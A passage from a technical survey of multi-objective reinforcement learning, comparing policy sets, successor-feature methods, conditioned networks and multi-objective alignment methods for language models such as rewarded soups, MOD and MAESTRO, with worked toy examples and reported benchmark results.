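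A grid that is too coarse can even make results worse. If the system measured a perfect network only at $w=0$ and $w=1$, a user at $w=0.5$ would get 5.5 instead of 7. Also measuring the network at the user's own preference prevents this, but it requires some test episodes for each new user.

The measurements are practical for two or three objectives but impractical for many. With ten 1,000-step episodes per preference and preference weights spaced 0.1 apart, they take 110,000 steps for two objectives, 660,000 for three and about 438 million for nine. Training D3PO on the nine-objective building took only 5 million steps.

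No published experiment seems to compare the same network with and without this step. Kubo and colleagues report an expected utility that credits each user with the best of a conditioned policy's results, which is roughly what users would get from selection from a grid. But they don't report what the same users would get with their own weights as the input, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Choosing again in every state

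The selection rule commits to one stored policy for the whole task. Generalised policy improvement, which *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced, makes a new choice in every state. It needs to know, for each stored policy, what would follow if the agent took a given action now and obeyed that policy afterwards. The successor features of a policy are this prediction:

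$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1+\gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2+\gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3+\cdots \mid s,a\big]$$

In the original setting, the entries of $\mathbf{r}$ count events such as picking up an object. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva point out that if the entries are the rewards on each objective, successor features are the same thing as the vector of predicted returns in multi-objective learning. The agent weights these predictions by the user's preferences and takes the action that looks best under any stored policy:

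$$\pi(s,\mathbf{w})=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{\pi_i\in\Pi}\;\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Suppose the set for the toy problem contains only right-right and left-left, and a user has $w=0.5$. The selection rule achieves a value of 5.5. Generalised policy improvement also evaluates going straight, which neither stored policy does. Going straight ends the episode with (7,7), so it is worth 7 regardless of which stored policy would have followed, and the agent chooses it. With generalised policy improvement, these two stored policies are enough to serve every user optimally.

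With exact predictions, the result is never worse than the best stored policy. Let $M(s)$ be the highest utility that any single stored policy would earn from state $s$. The chosen action is worth at least $M(s)$ if the agent obeys some stored policy afterwards, because the policy that earns $M(s)$ was among the candidates. From the next state $s'$, no stored policy earns more than $M(s')$. Therefore

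$$M(s)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,M(s')\big]$$

The same inequality holds at $s'$ and at every later state, so one can keep substituting it into itself. This leaves the new policy's total utility on the right, so that utility is at least $M(s)$.

The new policy can still be suboptimal. Suppose the three routes are again behind a door, and an exit beside it returns (6,6). For a user at $w=0.5$, the door is worth 5.5 under both stored policies, so the agent takes the exit. It gets 6, which is better than either stored policy but dominated by the (7,7) behind the door. The agent misses the better route because the method computes the value of each action as if the agent would follow a single stored policy afterwards.

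Errors in the predictions are a more practical concern. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* restates a bound on the utility loss for stored policies that are optimal for the preferences $\mathbf{w}_i$:

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_i\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_i\rVert+\epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of a reward vector and $\epsilon$ the largest error in any predicted utility. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of 10 even for a user whose exact preference was in training. The selection rule, which relies on measured totals, loses at most twice the measurement error compared with the best stored policy. Generalised policy improvement also produces behaviour that nobody has measured, so it gives up the policy set's ability to quote a result in advance, unless someone runs the new policy first.

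### Deciding which policies to train

SFOLS, which Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva proposed in 2022, picks its training preferences by optimistic linear support and serves users by generalised policy improvement. The improvement step is useful only until the set of policies is a complete convex coverage set, because selecting the best policy in the set for each user's preferences is then already optimal.

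The experiments fit this description. In Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, three stored policies were enough to reproduce every result in the convex coverage set. On a simulated arm with four targets, generalised policy improvement did much better than the selection rule until SFOLS had trained about five policies. SFOLS had solved the task by then. Training on randomly chosen preferences had still not matched it after three times as many further rounds. Zahavy and colleagues' worst-case procedure stopped early in Deep Sea Treasure, as it did in the toy problem when it started from the straight route.

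*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) presents GPI-LS, which changes the order of training by selecting the corner weight where generalised policy improvement would raise utility most above the best stored policy. With right-right and left-left in the set, optimistic linear support estimates a possible gain of 4.5 at $w=0.5$, most of which no policy can achieve. GPI-LS calculates a gain of 1.5, which the agent could have immediately. A gain of zero doesn't show that the set is complete, so the algorithm still has to train at the remaining corner weights before it can stop.

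Each run starts from the best stored policy for the chosen weights, and the algorithm can add a policy to the set before that policy is fully trained. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues prove that the set never gets worse during training, and that it ends up complete to within a bounded error if the learner finds near-optimal rather than optimal policies. They also use generalised policy improvement to choose which simulated experiences to generate from a learned model of the environment. GPI-LS still takes longer with many objectives, which is why it ran out of time on the nine-objective building.

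### A whole set inside one network

Storing separate successor features for every policy takes more memory with each policy added, just as storing a set of policies does. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) train one network, $\boldsymbol{\psi}(s,a,\mathbf{z})$, to predict the successor features of the policy that is best for weights $\mathbf{z}$. The agent applies the user's weights $\mathbf{w}$ only afterwards, by computing $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}$. Thus $\mathbf{z}$ determines the policy and $\mathbf{w}$ is used to evaluate it, whereas an ordinary conditioned network uses a single input for both.

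Separating the two lets the designer choose a list of candidates $\mathcal{C}$ for $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\pi(s,\mathbf{w})=\arg\max_a\;\max_{\mathbf{z}\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}(s,a,\mathbf{z})$$

The method is a conditioned policy if the list contains only the user's own weights, and generalised policy improvement over a set if it contains the training preferences. The list can also contain both, which amounts to selecting from a grid in every state using predictions instead of measurements.

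Adding candidates can make the agent's choice worse. Borsa and colleagues give a bound with two terms, the distance from the user's weights to the nearest candidate and the worst prediction error among all the candidates. Adding the user's own weights reduces the first term to zero but may increase the second, since the network never trained on that policy. In the problem with the door, if the network predicted correctly for $\mathbf{z}=(0.5,0.5)$, the agent would value the door at 7 and go through it. If the network instead predicted (9,9) for moving left and then right, that would lead the agent to (2,2), because it chooses the highest predicted value even when that value is an overestimate.

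### Fewer stored policies

A convex coverage set can be very large, and *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) asks how few policies would do the same job. It builds on the option keyboard, which adds a learned meta-policy $\omega$ to generalised policy improvement. In each state the meta-policy supplies a set of weights, and the agent uses these in place of the user's:

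$$\pi(s,\mathbf{w})=\arg\max_a\;\max_{\pi_i\in\Pi}\;\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}\omega(s,\mathbf{w})$$

This solves the problem with the door. For the user at $w=0.5$, the meta-policy can supply the weights (0.8,0.2) at the door. Left-left then gives the door a value of 8.2, against 6 for the exit, so the agent goes in. Behind the door, the meta-policy supplies (0.5,0.5), and the agent goes straight for (7,7).

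The Option Keyboard Basis algorithm trains the meta-policy on corner weights and then looks for actions that would improve on it. If it still finds one after the meta-policy has converged, no choice of weights can make the stored policies take that action, so the algorithm trains a new policy. With exact learning, the final collection provably serves every weighted-sum user optimally and is no larger than the smallest convex coverage set. It can also serve some users whose utility isn't a weighted sum, as long as the right action in every state is one that some weighted-sum user would want.

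On Minecart, *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* reports near-optimal results with two or three stored policies. On a robot arm that moves a block towards several targets, its method's lead over SFOLS grew as the number of objectives rose from two to eight. Both methods had the same number of steps per round, although the new method spent half of them on its meta-policy.

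The meta-policy takes the user's weights as an input, so it is a conditioned policy and can fail at an unseen preference in the same ways. The algorithm already runs the meta-policy at every preference it has trained on, stores the return vectors and removes the dominated ones. It uses this list to find new corner weights, but the selection rule could also use the list when serving users, as a safeguard against these failures.

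### Generating a separate network for each preference

PSL-MORL tackles a different weakness, the conflict between preferences that have to share one set of parameters. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the parameters of another network. It takes the user's weights and generates a policy network for them, so nobody has to store a set. Because generated parameters alone made training unstable, the method mixes them with ordinary shared parameters $\theta_1$:

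$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1+\alpha\,\phi(\mathbf{w})$$

where $\phi(\mathbf{w})$ is the hypernetwork's output and $\alpha$ is a constant chosen for each task. The table gives mean hypervolume over six seeds on robot tasks with two objectives. PG-MORL is the prediction-guided policy set and PD-MORL an ordinary conditioned policy.

| Task | PG-MORL | PD-MORL | PSL-MORL | Hypernetwork alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
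| Walker (×10⁶) | 4.82 | 5.41 | 5.36 | 1.47 |
| Cheetah (×10⁶) | 5.77 | 5.89 | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| Four-legged robot (×10⁶) | 6.35 | 7.48 | 8.63 | 1.39 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.57 | 3.21 | 3.22 | 2.11 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 2.02 | 1.88 | 1.95 | 0.83 |

PSL-MORL had the best average rank of the eight methods compared, in both hypervolume and sparsity. Its only large hypervolume lead over PD-MORL was on the four-legged robot.

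Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to capacity, and they prove that their model can represent a richer class of functions than PD-MORL's. Their ablation, however, points to how well the training works. When they added the two sets of parameters without the factors $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, hypervolume on the four-legged robot fell from 8.63 to 4.27. Both versions can represent the same policies, since training can absorb a constant factor into the parameters, so the drop must come from less effective training rather than lower capacity.

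The generated parameters also change gradually with the preference, so the hypernetwork still has difficulty with jumps between very different behaviours. The hypervolume and sparsity scores don't show how many of its results were dominated. On one of Jiang and colleagues' problems, most of the results from a method called Pareto Set Learning were dominated.

### Asking for a return instead of stating weights

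Pareto Conditioned Networks replace the preference vector with the result the user wants. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, give the network the current state, a desired return vector and a desired number of remaining steps. Training works by imitation:

1. The agent completes an episode, and the algorithm calculates the return that the agent went on to earn from each step.
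2. It stores each state with that return and the number of steps left, and labels it with the action the agent took.
3. The network learns to predict the action from the other three.
4. To explore, the algorithm picks an undominated return from its data and raises one objective by a random amount, at most one standard deviation of that objective among the undominated returns. It then asks the network for the result.

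During an episode, the agent subtracts each reward it receives from the desired return, so the input always shows the return it still has to earn.

Because the network doesn't use a weighted sum, it can learn results in concave parts of the front, such as a straight route that gives only (5,5). On Deep Sea Treasure with a concave front of ten points, Pareto Conditioned Networks were the only method of the three tested to find all ten. The Radial Algorithm, which trains separate policies with fixed weights, found only the two extremes, yet its hypervolume was 98% of the conditioned network's. On artificial grid worlds with up to nine objectives, the conditioned network also did better than both competitors when there were more than four objectives.

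A user may request an impossible return, such as (9,9) in the toy problem, for which the training data contains no correct action. Reymond and colleagues expect the network to produce returns only in the range of its training data, and to remain reliable when the request is slightly higher, so their exploration step raises a single objective by a limited amount. For requests further outside that range, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

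Asking for too little can also go wrong, because the network matches the request rather than maximizing the return. Suppose it treats an unfamiliar request like the nearest return in its training data. A user who needs at least 4 on each objective asks for (4,4), which is closer to the failed route's (2,2) than to the (7,7) from going straight. If the failed route is still in the data, the network reproduces it, although going straight would have more than met the user's needs.

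The sensible procedure is to show users the undominated returns that the agent has already achieved and let them pick one. Reymond and colleagues intend the method to work this way, which makes it a conditioned policy with a built-in selection rule. But the stored returns come from single episodes, so luck can distort them. For example, a gamble might give (12,12) one time in ten and (0,0) otherwise. A lucky episode puts (12,12) on the list, where it dominates everything else, but users who choose it receive (1.2,1.2) on average. Running the network several times for each listed return would expose the problem.

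### A conditioned policy that supplies an archive

MOME-P2C keeps the policy set and uses a preference-conditioned policy to improve it. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) builds MOME-P2C on an evolutionary method that looks for solutions with different features as well as different trade-offs. That method divides the possible features into cells, and each cell holds its own front of undominated policies. These policies are specialised and take no preference as input.

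Alongside the archive, the algorithm trains a conditioned actor and critic on the experience from all the policies it tests. It uses the critic to adjust a stored policy towards a randomly drawn preference, which produces a new candidate. It also creates candidates by fixing the conditioned actor's preference input at sampled values, which turns the actor into ordinary policies. The algorithm runs each candidate and stores it only if no policy in the same archive cell dominates it.

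Of these methods, this one comes closest to selecting from a conditioned policy's measured results. If the conditioned policy responds poorly to a preference, that wastes a few test episodes during training but never affects a user. Janmohamed and colleagues chose to store specialised policies because earlier work had found that conditioned ones tend to do worse at any given preference. Their method also uses one shared actor and critic, whereas their previous method needed a separate pair for each objective.

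On six robot tasks, two of them with three objectives, MOME-P2C matched or beat other methods designed to fill cells with diverse behaviour. The results therefore don't show whether the archive serves users better than C-MORL or the conditioned actor alone would.

### Training for rewards outside the weighted sums

Successor features give optimal policies only for rewards that are linear combinations of the chosen features, and it is unclear which features to choose (Ollivier, 2025, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*). This limit affects every method based on successor features. Reward-free reinforcement learning tries to learn suitable features from the environment, so that the agent can handle any reward function it later receives.

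Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this idea in a method called MORL-FB. A "backward" network $\mathbf{B}$ turns each state and action into a long vector, and the algorithm summarises a user's preferences by averaging over stored experience:

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(s,a)\big]$$

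A "forward" network $\mathbf{F}$ then predicts the value of each action as $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})^{\top}\mathbf{z}$. For two objectives, the codes $\mathbf{z}$ of all possible users lie on a plane in a space of up to 300 dimensions. Training only on that plane gave the agent too little variety, so Chen and colleagues calculate each code from a random sample of the experience, which scatters the codes around the plane. Each scattered code corresponds to a slightly different reward function, so the network trains on many tasks close to the ones users will set.

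They tested whether this helps with unseen preferences. They trained only on the preferences that put all the weight on a single objective, plus the equal mixture of all objectives, and evaluated across the whole range. PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve, the strongest conditioned competitors, performed clearly worse than with full training, while MORL-FB's performance hardly changed. All the test preferences lay between trained ones, which is the easier kind of generalisation, but the two-objective tasks had only three training preferences, so the gaps between them were wide.

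The next table compares fully trained MORL-FB with PD-MORL, including its preference interpolator, which takes three to five times more training samples. Utility here is what users receive on average. The last column gives the share of paired test episodes in which PD-MORL did at least as well as MORL-FB.

| Task (number of objectives) | Utility, PD-MORL | Utility, MORL-FB | PD-MORL at least as good |
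|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (2) | 5,620 | 7,690 | 7% |
| Walker (2) | 2,180 | 2,230 | 56% |
| Hopper (3) | 2,260 | 2,360 | 20% |
| Four-legged robot (3) | 3,590 | 3,430 | 60% |
| Humanoid (2) | 293 | 813 | 33% |
| Humanoid (5) | 930 | 1,110 | 43% |

MORL-FB has the higher average on five of the six tasks. However, its hopper result matches a version with 150-dimensional codes, while Chen and colleagues list 300 dimensions as their setting. With 300 dimensions, MORL-FB scored 2,010 on hopper, below PD-MORL.

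MORL-FB can also accept an objective that was absent from training. Chen and colleagues trained it on a hopper with two objectives and then used it, without retraining, on versions with three and four objectives, which added rewards such as jump height. This would partly help the user whose robot wakes the neighbours, but someone would still have to notice the problem and score the stored experience for noise, and that experience would have to include some quiet routes.

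## How does the choice look for language models?

Users of a language model may differ in how much they want its answers to be helpful, harmless, brief or funny. Developers usually measure each quality with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers to prompts. These qualities can conflict. Lee and colleagues used one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness to rank pairs of answers from a model trained for neither. The two rankings agreed on only 26% of pairs, whereas unrelated scores would agree on about half.

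*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) gives three answers to a user who asks how to hack an entire computer network. The last column shows which users each answer suits best, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice on breaking in | 0.91 | 0.18 | $w > 0.68$ |
| Refusal that points to legitimate security resources | 0.65 | 0.74 | $0.125 < w < 0.68$ |
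| Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0.79 | $w < 0.125$ |

This has the same structure as the toy problem, with text instead of routes. A model that chooses at random between the advice and the bare refusal averages about (0.61, 0.49), and the constructive refusal dominates that average.

### One trained model per preference

The direct approach is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, or MORLHF. It fixes a preference vector, adds up the weighted reward-model scores and trains a model on the total. Training normally also penalises the model for moving away from the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a user gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

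$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

These probabilities change gradually with the weights, without the jumps that a smooth network can't reproduce in the toy problem. This makes conditioning easier for language models than for an agent that only maximises utility.

Because of the penalty, however, even perfect training at the user's own preference can return a result that is dominated in the raw scores. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, a user with $w=0.5$ gets the constructive refusal 69% of the time and each of the others 15%. The average result is (0.64,0.66), and always giving the constructive refusal would dominate it.

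MORLHF needs a separate training run for every preference. Lee and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, and training it for eleven preferences took 102 GPU hours. Storing eleven full copies at two bytes per parameter would take about 154 gigabytes. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce this by storing only the change to each weight matrix, as the product of two thin matrices. At the rank of 64 that Lee and colleagues used, the thin matrices for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns hold about 3% as many numbers as the original. With adapters, training is a bigger obstacle than storage.

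A user whose preference falls between two trained preferences has to take one of the stored models. The selection rule ensures that no other stored model dominates the chosen one, but the user may lose utility if the trained preferences are far apart.

### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one specialist per objective and builds every other model by averaging their parameters:

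$$\theta(\mathbf{w})=\sum_m w_m\,\theta^{(m)}$$

Training the specialists for two objectives took Lee and colleagues 18.5 GPU hours. Each specialist is trained for an extreme preference, so every user's preference lies between trained ones. But nobody trains or measures the averaged model, so it may give a dominated result.

The average model can be compared with a coin toss that picks one of the specialists at random. If the average model scores below the coin toss on every objective, the coin toss dominates it. The average model is at least as good as the coin toss if each objective's return is concave along the straight line between the two specialists' parameters. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) bounds the loss from averaging when performance stays high along that line, and reports averaged models that did better than the coin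 toss, though these models generate motion rather than text. A model can also beat the coin toss and still be much worse than the best available response. In the hacking example, a result of (0.62, 0.50) would beat the coin toss but be far worse than the constructive refusal.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis, gives a proof that averaging can miss the best policy. It uses a small network with three possible outputs and three objectives, each of which rewards one output:

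1. The network multiplies two layers of parameters. Each specialist has a 1 in its own position in both layers and zeros elsewhere.
2. Averaging with coefficients $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$ puts each coefficient into both layers, so the three outputs get scores of $\lambda_1^2,\lambda_2^2,\lambda_3^2$.
3. For a user with weights (0,1/3,2/3), the best policy needs scores of $t$, $t+1/3$ and $t+2/3$ for some $t$.
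4. The coefficients would then be the square roots of these scores. Their sum is at least 1.39, but the coefficients must sum to 1, so no average gives the best policy.

The example shows that averaging can fail, but using the user's weights as coefficients lowers this user's utility after the penalty by only about 1%. The result isn't dominated in the raw scores either, because the three expected rewards are probabilities that always sum to 1.

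Kong and colleagues measured how much averaging loses. For each prompt, they tried many coefficients, kept the best for the user's preference, and compared the result with using the preference weights as coefficients. With equal weights on helpfulness and safety, utility rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The largest gain, on a summarisation task, was 24.7%. These figures are upper limits, because the comparison picks coefficients after seeing the scores, and some of the best scores may be due to luck. Even users who care about a single objective, and would otherwise get the specialist, gained 1.5 to 19%.

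Bone Soups, a later variant, trains its specialists on mixed preferences, such as 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, and adjusts the coefficients to compensate. A user who gives the first objective a weight of 0.9 is outside the trained range. If the coefficients exactly undo the mixing, this user gets 1.5 times the first specialist minus half of the second. With specialists at 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, the coefficients are 2.5 and −1.5, which magnify errors much more. That may be why Lee and colleagues saw the front collapse at 0.6, the value the original Bone Soups paper recommends.

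### Combining models while they write

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from 2024, leaves the specialists separate and combines their predictions. There is a good reason to multiply probabilities instead of averaging parameters. If each specialist is exactly the best policy for its own objective under the penalty, then

$$\prod_m \pi_m(y\mid x)^{w_m}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

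which is the best policy for the user. In the hacking example with $\beta=0.1$, the helpful specialist gives the constructive refusal 7% of the time and the safe specialist 38%. Choosing a specialist at random gives it 22% of the time, but the product gives the correct 69%, because each specialist nearly rules out the other's favourite answer.

The formula applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MOD combines the specialists' next-token probabilities without accounting for which openings lead to answers that suit both objectives. It therefore only approximates the formula, and it can produce a dominated result even with perfect specialists. It also has to run every specialist for every token.

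*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) chooses between longer pieces of text. One model proposes seven possible next steps, and three adapters score each step for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system weights these scores by the user's preferences, compares the candidates in pairs and uses the resulting ratings to sample one. This resembles applying the selection rule at every step. A new preference changes only the weights in a sum, which takes 0.05 milliseconds. In tests across the range of preferences, Swiss-Knife reached a balanced score of 0.797, against 0.750 for the best of five other decoding methods. However, it can choose only from the seven candidates, and a step that scores well may still lead to a poor answer.

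### One model that receives the preference

Several methods from 2024 train a single conditioned model. They differ mainly in how the preference enters:

- **Rewards-in-Context (RiC)** writes a target score for each objective into the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers with those scores. It needs to know the range of each score and how to turn a user's weights into targets. A target combination that no training answer achieved has no correct answer to imitate.
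- **Panacea** puts the preference weights inside the adapters, where they scale the parts of each update that belong to the different objectives.
- **Conditional Language Policy** keeps several copies of some parameters and mixes them by the user's weights. Unlike rewarded soups, it trains the mixtures themselves.

All of these methods rely on the network to generalise to preferences between those sampled in training, with the same risk of dominated results as other conditioned policies. The network may be poorly trained for preferences near the extremes if training samples mostly balanced ones.

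A conditioned language model can also fail to respond to the preference it is given. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, which trains the model on pairs of its own answers to favor the one with higher utility. On LLaMA-2-7B, the Pareto front stayed collapsed even after further training. If the model's answers hardly differ on the objectives, changing the weights rarely changes which answer wins, so the model has little to learn from. The original work used a larger model, trained all its parameters and produced a spread-out front. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) addresses the problem by rewarding a stronger statistical link between preferences and answers, much as D3PO's diversity term does.

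### Training on the preferences with the worst results

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, writes the weights into the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. During training it keeps changing which preferences it samples. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a family of distributions over weights that sum to one, with one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. Raising one parameter favours that objective, and raising all of them favours balanced weights. Training starts from a uniform distribution and repeats these steps:

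1. Draw eight preferences, generate an answer for each and compute its utility $R_j$. For this step only, the method uses scores relative to the rest of the batch, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate.
2. For each objective, calculate whether answers did better or worse than average when its weight was unusually high:

$$g_i=\frac18\sum_{j}\big(R_j-\bar R\big)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big)$$

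3. Replace $\alpha_i$ by $\alpha_i e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. This shifts sampling towards preferences with low utility.
4. Draw preferences for 64 prompts from the new distribution and update the model with PPO on the weighted sum of the original scores.

Like Zahavy and colleagues' worst-case procedure, this one targets preferences with low utility rather than those with a large utility loss. Given a perfect policy for the toy problem, it would keep sampling the middle of the range even though nothing there could be improved. Lee and colleagues report that utility was much lower for balanced preferences and that sampling concentrated on them. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that humour against helpfulness needed more samples near the extremes, unless the sampling shifted considerably during training. With two objectives, the Dirichlet distribution also can't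 concentrate on two separate regions inside the range, such as those around the toy problem's two switching points.

Still, the method worked better than any of the three fixed distributions tested. The improvement was modest for harmlessness against helpfulness and large for humour against helpfulness.

The next table compares MAESTRO with other methods on BeaverTails, a set of prompts mostly about harmful subjects. Each figure is an average over five seeds, and the preferences are 0.1 apart. "Average" is the average utility that users receive, and "lowest" and "highest" are the utilities for the preferences with the worst and best results. The highest utility is the lowest plus the gap that Lee and colleagues report.

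| Method | GPU hours | Harmless–helpful: average | Lowest | Highest | Humour–helpful: average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 2.26 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
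| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 2.19 |

MAESTRO has the best average and worst-case utility on both pairs, and the highest hypervolume, but its maximum utility is below that of three of the four other methods. It does somewhat worse for the users who are easiest to satisfy, most likely those who care about one objective, and better by a larger margin for everyone else, as expected from its sampling. Describing the objectives in the prompt also contributes, since the fronts got worse at the extremes without the description.

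Lee and colleagues compare MAESTRO with MORLHF only in plots, where MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separately trained models. It trains in 9 hours, about as long as one MORLHF run and less than a tenth of the time needed for all of them. No model can do better on a preference than one trained optimally for it, so wherever MAESTRO did better, the MORLHF runs had fallen short of their optimum. Fixed weights may not be the best way to train for a fixed trade-off either. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights while training a model on mathematics problems, with accuracy and conciseness among the objectives. The weight on conciseness soon settled at about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing, and the resulting fronts dominated those of all the baselines.

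MAESTRO did less well on summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. It ranked third of the five methods in average utility and fourth in the worst case, and many of its own results were dominated by others. The two objectives hardly conflict, so the preference makes little difference. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every preference, and even MORLHF's separate models differed only slightly.

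In another test, Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it to trade humour against helpfulness, changing only the prompt. They also tried the reverse. The models covered most of a front, and their results spanned a range four to five times as wide as the original model's on the same prompts. A conditioned language model can therefore respond to an objective absent from training if someone can describe it in words, unlike a robot controller with a fixed list of numerical inputs.

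### What the optimality proof assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy's results are close to Pareto-optimal by assuming that one setting of the network's parameters comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable utility at every preference, which they call simultaneous realizability. Such a setting is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst case. Panacea's proof makes the same assumption with $\varepsilon=0$.

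The proof shows that such a network would be good, but not that one exists or that training would find it. A policy can also achieve the best worst case without being good for everyone, as always going straight does in the toy problem.

Lee and colleagues say the assumption can be tested by comparing MAESTRO with the best model for each preference, and they cite its match with MORLHF's fronts as support. The utilities in the table suggest otherwise. At the preference where Bone Soups reaches a utility of 2.41 on harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO reaches at most 1.92, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.49 for the trained model. For a user with equal weights, the guarantee would then allow another policy to be better by almost 1 on one objective without being worse on the other, which is a large margin when average utility is 1.32. Some of the shortfall comes from the penalty for moving away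 from the original model, which Lee and colleagues include in $\varepsilon$.

### A stored set of small networks

*Evolutionary Soups* applies the policy-set design to language models without storing a full model for each policy. Kong and colleagues train one specialist adapter per objective and then freeze the adapters. Each policy in the set is a gating network that sets how much of each specialist to use at every layer of the language model. With LLaMA-2-7B, a gating network has about a million parameters, so a whole set is tiny compared with the language model.

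The gating networks don't take the user's preference as input. An evolutionary algorithm combines and randomly changes them, scores them on fresh prompts, removes the dominated ones and keeps those that add the most hypervolume. Each set holds up to 20 networks for two objectives and up to 40 for three. When a user supplies a preference, the selection rule picks a network from the set.

On three tasks, *Evolutionary Soups* gave the highest average utility of the methods that can serve a new preference without retraining, including rewarded soups, MOD and RiC. MORLHF did better on an assistant task with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, because the gating networks in *Evolutionary Soups* can only recombine what the frozen specialists already do. Rewarded soups used the preference weights directly as coefficients in these tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over it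 came from better networks and how much from selecting by measured results. Each method other than *Evolutionary Soups* and rewarded soups had only one run.

Kong and colleagues expect problems with many objectives to need larger sets of policies, and generating and scoring text for every candidate is already the most demanding part of their method. No published test seems to compare their method with MAESTRO. Both studies used LLaMA-2-7B and BeaverTails, but they scored the outputs differently, so their utilities aren't comparable.

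### Do existing methods miss the Pareto front?

Agnihotri argues that existing alignment techniques "consistently fail to reach the Pareto front". The main evidence is an artificial problem in which inputs $x$ and answers $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1, with objectives

$$r_1=e^x+\sqrt y-y,\qquad r_2=-\sin x-y^2$$

Agnihotri trained policies with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons between answers. The comparisons reflected only $r_1$, only $r_2$, only cases where both agreed, or one weighted sum of the two. All of these policies missed large parts of the front. Maximising $r_1$ while keeping $r_2$ above a minimum came close to the front.

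This doesn't show that weighted sums are at fault, because varying the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal answer. For any input, $r_1$ is highest at $y=1/4$ and $r_2$ at $y=0$, and all the answers between are Pareto-optimal. As the weight on $r_1$ rises from 0 to 1, the answer with the highest weighted sum moves steadily from 0 to 1/4, passing about 0.15 at equal weights. Any one fixed weighting reaches only one of these answers. In a second problem, weighted sums skip the middle answers, but a random choice between the extremes dominates those middle answers.

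The comparison was also uneven, because the constrained method had the exact reward functions while DPO had to learn from noisy comparisons. Agnihotri objects that RiC and rewarded soups also reduce the objectives to one score, but didn't test them on these problems. Since both methods let the weights or targets vary, the criticism of a single fixed weighting doesn't directly apply to them.

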